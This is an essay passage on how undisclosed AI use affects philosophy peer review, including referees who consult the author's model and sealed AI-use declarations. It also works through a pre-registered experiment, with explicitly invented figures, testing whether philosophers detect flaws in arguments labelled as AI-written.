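Undisclosed AI use also makes it harder to judge what it means when philosophers adopt an AI's answer. Suppose ten papers defend the AI's answer to the non-identity problem, all under philosophers' names. If six of those philosophers took their arguments from that AI, an onlooker would see ten people agreeing with it and not know that some of the agreement came from the AI itself.

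Some rules are easier to enforce because they concern the text itself. ScienceAlert reports that the preprint site arXiv will ban authors for a year if their papers contain clear evidence that they didn't check an AI's output. A moderator doesn't need to know who wrote a paper to confirm that a reference is invented, so this kind of rule fits well with blind review, although it won't catch a false premise.

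### Referees who consult the author's model

According to ScienceAlert, a study by the journal *Organization Science* found that submissions have risen dramatically and their quality has dropped since the release of ChatGPT. The researchers fear "an equilibrium of more rather than better research". Referees with more papers to read have more reason to hand the reviewing to an AI model.

Some philosophers may already be using AI to write referee reports. Daily Nous' *Illicit Use of AI by Philosophers Refereeing for Journals* (2026) takes a PhD student's experience with a well-known philosophy journal as a sign that AI-written reviews have reached the discipline. In Justice Everywhere's *Can Our Current Academic Model Go On in the Age of AI?*, the contributor describes a colleague who received an apparently AI-generated report from a leading journal. Both cases rest on the recipients' impressions,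 and neither shows how common the practice is. Publishers prohibit some uses of AI in refereeing. According to Daily Nous, for example, Oxford Academic bars reviewers from uploading manuscripts to AI tools.

Referees who ignore such rules may all consult the same model, and the author has probably consulted it already. Suppose an author has 100 drafts, of which 40 are sound and 60 are flawed. She checks them with a model that passes every sound draft and catches 60% of the flawed ones, and she drops the 36 it catches. She submits the other 64, of which 62.5% are sound. If a referee relies on the same model and gets the same results, the referee will approve all 64, and an accepted paper will still have a 62.5% chance of being sound. A second referee who does the same will not change that percentage.

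The model was useful only once in this example, before submission. A referee who reads the papers herself and catches 60% of the flaws the model missed will accept 40 sound papers and about ten flawed ones, so about 81% of the papers she accepts will be sound. Singer's suggestion that human and AI reviewers should agree therefore works best if the AI reviewer is a different model from the one the author used and the human reviewers consult neither.

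Models from different companies may still apply similar standards. The political scientist Gary King and his Harvard colleague Steven Worthington recently claimed that language models outperform human peer reviewers on many measures. In *The Machine Starts*, Musgrave thinks they overclaimed, and describes a worry that review prompts would lock in whatever views dominated a discipline when AI review began. In philosophy, a widely used prompt that told models to respect common intuitions about cases could make a hundred reviews agree for the same bad reason.

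Musgrave also gave the paper to Claude, which confirmed and extended his criticisms. He had read the paper himself, so he could compare the two assessments. A referee who asks Claude first can't make that comparison, because she already knows Claude's opinion when she forms her own.

The machine learning conference ICLR tried to preserve this order. For its 2027 meeting, it allowed reviewers limited help from AI but required them to disclose it and report the assessment they had first written themselves. Jessica, in *Can peer review survive unrestricted AI use by reviewers?*, says that Pangram gave about half of the reviews of her submissions a score above 50%. She can't be sure how those reviewers worked, and some may have formed an opinion before asking an AI to write it up. But a reviewer willing to let an AI write her review could also let it write the "original" assessment. ICML's hidden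 marks can catch reviewers who give the file to an AI, but not those who disguise having done so.

### When to reveal the source

The simplest remedy is to disclose AI use only to the editor. The referees' verdicts stay blind, and readers can learn the source on publication, but the editor's decisions aren't blind. Of the dozen or so papers that Easwaran suspected of being AI-written, only one seemed promising enough to send to a referee. He had substantive complaints about the others, such as formal machinery that the authors set up and never used, but an onlooker can't tell how he would have treated them if he hadn't suspected AI. A journal could give the declaration to a managing editor who doesn't select papers or referees.

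A journal could also seal the declaration until it has made its final decision, so that the editor would be blind too. It would then tell the referees who or what had produced the paper and could ask them for a second verdict, which it would publish separately from the first. Authors would have little reason to hide AI use if the journal promised never to reverse an acceptance because of the source. *Philosophy & Public Affairs* couldn't make that promise while banning AI-authored papers.

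The journal would also have to open rejected authors' declarations, because readers couldn't interpret ten acceptances without knowing whether they came from 12 AI submissions or 400. It could publish the totals without naming anyone. As long as authors were honest, readers could then compare how AI papers and other papers had fared with the same blind referees.

Sealing the declaration doesn't resolve van Rooij's objection, because she wants to choose what she reviews. The journal could ask all its referees in advance whether they are willing to judge papers without knowing how the authors produced them. If some refused, someone outside the editorial decision would have to open the declarations and send those referees only papers whose authors said they hadn't used AI. The referees who agreed would still differ from the profession as a whole, and might be friendlier to AI. But they would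 judge papers produced both with and without AI, so general leniency wouldn't favour either kind.

Some philosophers would prefer a separate track for AI papers, so that referees and readers could avoid them. Every judge would know the source of the papers and would have chosen to take part. Acceptance would also depend on the quality of the other submissions. If only five of 100 submissions were sound and the track accepted the best ten, at least five accepted papers would be flawed even if the judges made no mistakes. The track should therefore apply a fixed standard and leave places empty when too few papers meet it.

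Venues that publish only AI work have the same weaknesses as evidence, and they offer no comparison with papers by people unless the editors include some without saying so. They may still get more honest information from authors, because an author has less to lose by describing exactly what AI did when everyone else uses it too. *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered Philosophy* (2025) proposes a journal for work done openly with AI, and argues that the first debates about AI in philosophy ignored the structural problems of scholars who work this way. The AI Philosophy Competition already asks entrants to report how they produced their essays. If they also had to report how many drafts they discarded, readers could judge whether a winning essay was typical of the system or the best of 500 attempts.

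## A pre-registered panel worked through with numbers

A journal that kept every declaration of AI use sealed until its final decision still wouldn't know which of its accepted papers were flawed. To learn whether philosophers check an AI's arguments, an organiser needs an experiment in which she controls both the stated source and the soundness of what they read. She could make the result look better afterwards, for instance by leaving out the panellists who missed the most flaws. *Pre-registration* is meant to prevent this by having her publish the design, the measures and how she will interpret each possible result before she collects data.

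### What pre-registration changes

Pick, Takola and colleagues, in *Pre-registration and Registered Reports in Ecology and Evolutionary Biology*, describe a pre-registration as a time-stamped research plan that nobody can edit later. In a *registered report*, a journal's referees also review the introduction and methods before the researchers collect any data, and the journal can then promise to publish the paper whatever the results. A second round of review checks whether the researchers kept to the plan. Under the Center for Open Science's minimum conditions, the journal can still reject the paper if the researchers depart from the plan or do poor work, but not because of the results.

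*An Excess of Positive Results* compared the first hypothesis in 71 registered reports in psychology with the first in 152 standard articles. The results supported the hypothesis in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the standard articles. Some of this gap may come from who chooses registered reports, since researchers who doubt their hypothesis have the most to gain from a promise of publication.

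The evidence for pre-registration without review is weaker. *Effectiveness of Preregistration in Psychology* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues) matched 193 pre-registered studies with 193 others and found no clear difference in effect size or in how often results were significant. The pre-registered studies had bigger samples, averaging 960 participants compared with 537. In sports science, *The Uptake of Preregistration* (Bennett, Blake and colleagues, 2026) found that results supported the hypothesis in 45% of pre-registered studies and 56% of others.

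One likely reason for these modest effects is that researchers often don't follow their plans. Bennett and colleagues examined 134 pre-registered papers that stated a hypothesis, and in 93 of them the hypothesis differed from the one in the plan or didn't appear there at all. The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy* reports that only 15 of 92 published studies of electrical activity in the brain fully kept to their plans, and that count included registered reports.

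Outside review of the plan may make the difference. In *Study preregistration*, Wiseman and Watt (2026) studied a registry for parapsychology whose administrators asked for changes to almost every plan. Researchers who used it found support for 16% of their hypotheses, compared with 47% in unregistered studies from the same journals. This is suggestive at best, because Watt helped to found the registry and researchers chose whether to use it. An organiser would still be wise to submit her panel as a registered report. Referees could object to a badly chosen flaw while she can still replace it, which matters because a small field won't have a second set of specialists who haven't seen the texts.

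Review also helps with a problem that pre-registration alone doesn't solve. Maziarz, in *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?*, argues that researchers can pick a favourable design and then register it, which he calls pre-hacking. For example, an organiser who wanted philosophers to look like careful checkers could register a plan to plant only obvious flaws, then follow it exactly.

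The journal *Experimental Philosophy*, whose launch Bauer (2025) announced in *Hot Off The Press*, already requires authors to pre-register their experiments. Its *Submissions* page also asks for at least three distinct versions of the scenario or other material, so that a result doesn't depend on one peculiar example.

### What to fix in advance

The plan must say who counts as an expert. For a panel on population ethics, the field that includes the non-identity problem, the organiser might invite everyone who has published at least two peer-reviewed papers on it in the past ten years. If she left this open, she could decide that doctoral students weren't experts after seeing that they had missed most of the flaws.

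Someone other than the organiser should choose the positions. A colleague could list 24 open questions in the field, and the organiser would take the AI's first answer to each, with a supporting argument of about 600 words. Specialists outside the panel then certify a second version of each argument that contains one planted flaw. If they find a serious mistake in the original, the organiser replaces that question with the next one on the list. Because this removes the AI's seriously flawed arguments, the panel can test whether philosophers notice when an argument fails, but not how often the AI argues well.

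The main question should be whether the argument, as written, gives good reason to accept its conclusion, since a panellist may already accept or reject that conclusion. To *endorse* an argument here means to answer yes.

The organiser should keep panellists who rush, even though survey researchers often drop such participants, because careless reading is part of what the panel measures. Suppose half the panellists check, endorsing 60% of intact arguments and 20% of flawed ones, while the other half skim and endorse 70% of both. The whole panel then endorses 65% of intact arguments and 45% of flawed ones, a likelihood ratio of about 1.4. If the organiser dropped the skimmers, the ratio would be 3, and an onlooker would give the panel's endorsements far too much weight. The organiser should exclude only people who had seen the texts before or helped to certify them.

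Small choices like these add up. Maziarz cites a simulation in which varying five decisions about data and analysis raised the chance of a false positive from 5% to over 60%.

### The panel, step by step

Each philosopher receives eight of the 24 arguments at random, four intact and four flawed, and never both versions of the same one. A coin toss decides whether all or none of the eight carry a note that an AI system produced the argument. The note is accurate, since an AI wrote the arguments apart from the planted changes. Every philosopher is told in the instructions that some arguments contain planted flaws.

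If the same philosopher saw both labelled and unlabelled arguments, she would probably guess the purpose of the experiment and assume that a person had written the unlabelled ones. For each argument, she:

1. gives her own answer to the question before reading;
2. reads the argument and says whether she endorses it;
3. writes down her reasons and names the weakest step.

After the eighth argument, philosophers in the unlabelled group guess who or what wrote the texts, while those in the labelled group report what they read in the note. Two coders then compare each philosopher's reasons with a description of the planted flaw, without knowing which version or label she saw. The organiser can register the plan under an embargo, an option Pick and colleagues mention, so that panellists can't read it until the last verdict has been submitted.

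Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) ran a very similar experiment with doctors. In *Do as AI say*, they gave 138 radiologists and 127 less specialised physicians eight chest X-rays, each with a suggested diagnosis. Two of the eight suggestions were wrong. Human experts had written all the advice, but half of the doctors read that it came from an AI and the other half read that it came from an experienced radiologist.

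The radiologists rated the advice lower when it was labelled as AI, but the label made no clear difference to their own diagnoses. Wrong advice made those diagnoses less accurate. About 28% of the radiologists gave a wrong diagnosis every time the advice was wrong, while another 28% never did. The researchers found no significant evidence that the label changed the effect of wrong advice, but their estimate was too imprecise to rule out a sizeable change.

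The radiologists' ratings diverged from their diagnoses, so the panel's main measure should be endorsement of the argument, and any rating of its quality should be secondary. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, physicians rated advice higher when it carried an AI label. The direction of the effect is therefore also hard to predict, and the organiser should register a test that would detect a shift in either direction.

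Experts may be less likely to follow incorrect AI advice. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* reviews 13 studies that separated correct from incorrect advice, and two of them found this effect.

### An invented result

Suppose the panel produces these invented figures:

| | Endorse intact version | Endorse flawed version | Discrimination | Likelihood ratio |
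|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI label | 62% | 54% | 8 points | 1.15 |
| No label | 55% | 30% | 25 points | 1.83 |

The label raises endorsement of intact arguments by 7 points and of flawed ones by 24. An onlooker who starts out thinking an argument is as likely to be intact as flawed should be 65% confident that it is intact after one endorsement from the unlabelled group, but only 53% confident after one from the labelled group. If the organiser had used only intact arguments, she would have seen a modest rise in endorsement and missed that the label made panellists worse at telling intact arguments from flawed ones.

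Greater leniency alone can't explain the labelled group's results, because on the signal detection model the group was worse at telling the versions apart. It endorsed 54% of flawed arguments and 62% of intact ones. With the unlabelled group's sensitivity, it would have endorsed about 77% of the intact ones.

Simple deference doesn't fit the results either. If some philosophers endorsed everything the AI wrote and the rest checked as usual, about 34% would have to defer to raise endorsement of flawed arguments from 30% to 54%. Endorsement of intact arguments would then be 70%. The results do fit a mixture in which 44% of the labelled group endorse whatever the AI wrote, 24% refuse to endorse anything it wrote, and 32% check as the unlabelled group does. The label may instead have made everyone read less closely.

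The written reasons could help separate these explanations. Philosophers who reject everything by an AI would seldom name the planted flaw. The prior answers would show who already agreed with the conclusion. If many in the unlabelled group guessed that an AI wrote the texts, the experiment probably understates the label's effect.

### How many philosophers it would take

The effect of interest is the 17-point drop in discrimination, from 25 points to 8. The organiser wants an 80% chance of detecting a drop of that size (80% power) and only a 5% chance of reporting a change when there is none. If p is the endorsement rate in each of the four cells of the table, the number of judgements needed per cell is:

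n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × the sum of p(1 − p) over the four cells / 0.17²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The sum in the formula is about 0.94, so n is about 255 judgements per cell. Four cells need about 1,020 judgements, or roughly 128 philosophers making eight each. If only two of each philosopher's eight arguments were flawed, as in Gaube's experiment, the panel would need about 170 philosophers.

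This calculation treats every judgement as if a different person had made it. A philosopher's general leniency matters little, because it cancels out when we compare her verdicts on intact and flawed arguments. But some philosophers are better than others at telling the two apart, and that variation remains in the comparison. If endorsement rates for each version have a standard deviation of 20 points across philosophers, and the gap between the two rates does too, the panel needs about 150 people.

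Arguments vary as well. If the label's effect on discrimination has a standard deviation of 10 points across arguments, the power of the 128-person panel would fall from 80% to about 68% with everyone reading the same eight arguments, but only to about 76% with a pool of 24.

Few specialisms have enough people to fill the panel. PhilPapers' *Target Population* lists 7,685 philosophers whom the 2020 PhilPapers survey tried to reach. Bourget and Chalmers' *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey* reports that 1,785 took part, or about 23%. At that rate, the organiser would have to invite about 650 qualified people to get 150. Ethics as a whole may have that many specialists, but the non-identity problem almost certainly doesn't. Eight arguments at half an hour each would take four hours, so she would probably have to pay people to get even 23%.

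She could combine several specialisms and give each philosopher arguments from her own field. The result would describe specialists in general, and specialists on the non-identity problem might be better or worse than average.

A small panel should drop the label and test only whether its members check. If the 20 specialists on the non-identity problem each judged eight unlabelled arguments, the panel would have about a 91% chance of detecting a 25-point discrimination, although the 95% confidence interval would run from about 10 to 40 points. If the organiser split the specialists between the two labels, the chance of detecting the 17-point drop would be only about 20%. The estimated drop would have to be at least 30 points to reach significance, so a significant result would greatly exaggerate the effect. Pick and colleagues describe the same problem in underpowered research as a whole.

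### Reading the possible outcomes

The plan should specify how to interpret each main pattern of results. Each pair in this table gives the endorsement rate for intact arguments, then for flawed ones. The figures are again invented.

| Pattern | No label | AI label | Ratio with AI label | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking | 55%, 30% | 55%, 30% | 1.83 | Philosophers notice some flaws, and the label makes no difference. |
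| Deference | 55%, 30% | 73%, 58% | 1.26 | Two-fifths endorse anything by an AI. |
| Distrust of AI | 55%, 30% | 44%, 24% | 1.83 | A fifth refuse anything by an AI. |
| Closer reading | 55%, 30% | 50%, 15% | 3.33 | The label makes philosophers check harder. |
| Indifference to soundness | 55%, 55% | 55%, 55% | 1 | Endorsement is no evidence that the argument lacks the flaw. |

Deference reduces discrimination to 15 points and distrust reduces it to 20, so the organiser can't conclude from a smaller gap alone that philosophers deferred. She can distinguish the two by the endorsement rate for flawed arguments, which rises under deference and falls under distrust. Distrust also doesn't change how much evidence an endorsement provides, because it removes the same proportion of endorsements from both versions.

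She also has to decide beforehand what would count as no effect. With 255 judgements per cell, the margin of error on the change in discrimination is about 12 points either way. If she observed no change, she could rule out a 17-point drop but not a 10-point one, and the plan should state this.

### Objections

A 600-word argument is much easier to check than a philosophy paper. If specialists miss flaws in short texts, they will probably miss them in long ones too, unless they save their effort for work that matters more. We learn less if they catch the flaws, because a long paper has many more places where a mistake could go unnoticed. The organiser could add a test with full papers, but detecting a 25-point discrimination would take about 116 specialists reading one paper each. At two days per paper, that is 232 days of work for a single comparison.

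Philosophers may also need years to assess a position, while colleagues publish objections and the author replies. A panel can't reproduce that process, but it can measure how much the first endorsements are worth as evidence, and those endorsements influence what people read and teach. The organiser could ask the same panellists again later. Bourget and Chalmers's survey tracked how philosophers' views had changed since 2009, so long follow-ups are possible. By then, however, both groups would have read the same replies, and the label's effect might have disappeared.

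Certifying a flaw may also beg a disputed philosophical question. Suppose the certifiers treat a step as invalid because they reject a theory of harm on which it would be valid. A panellist who holds that theory and endorses the argument has made no mistake, but the organiser would count her as having missed a flaw. Such errors make philosophers look worse at checking than they are, and some will occur even if the organiser tries to plant only flaws that philosophers on every side recognise. If 10% of the certified flaws in the invented result weren't really flaws, and the unlabelled group endorsed those arguments as often as intact ones, the group's true likelihood ratio would be about 2.0 instead of 1.83.

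Finally, the panellists are volunteers who know they are being tested, and people who agree to spend four hours looking for mistakes may be unusually careful. The warning may also weaken deference, since a philosopher who expects planted flaws has less reason to trust the AI's record. A label effect that appears despite the warning is therefore likely to be larger among philosophers who read an AI's paper without being warned.
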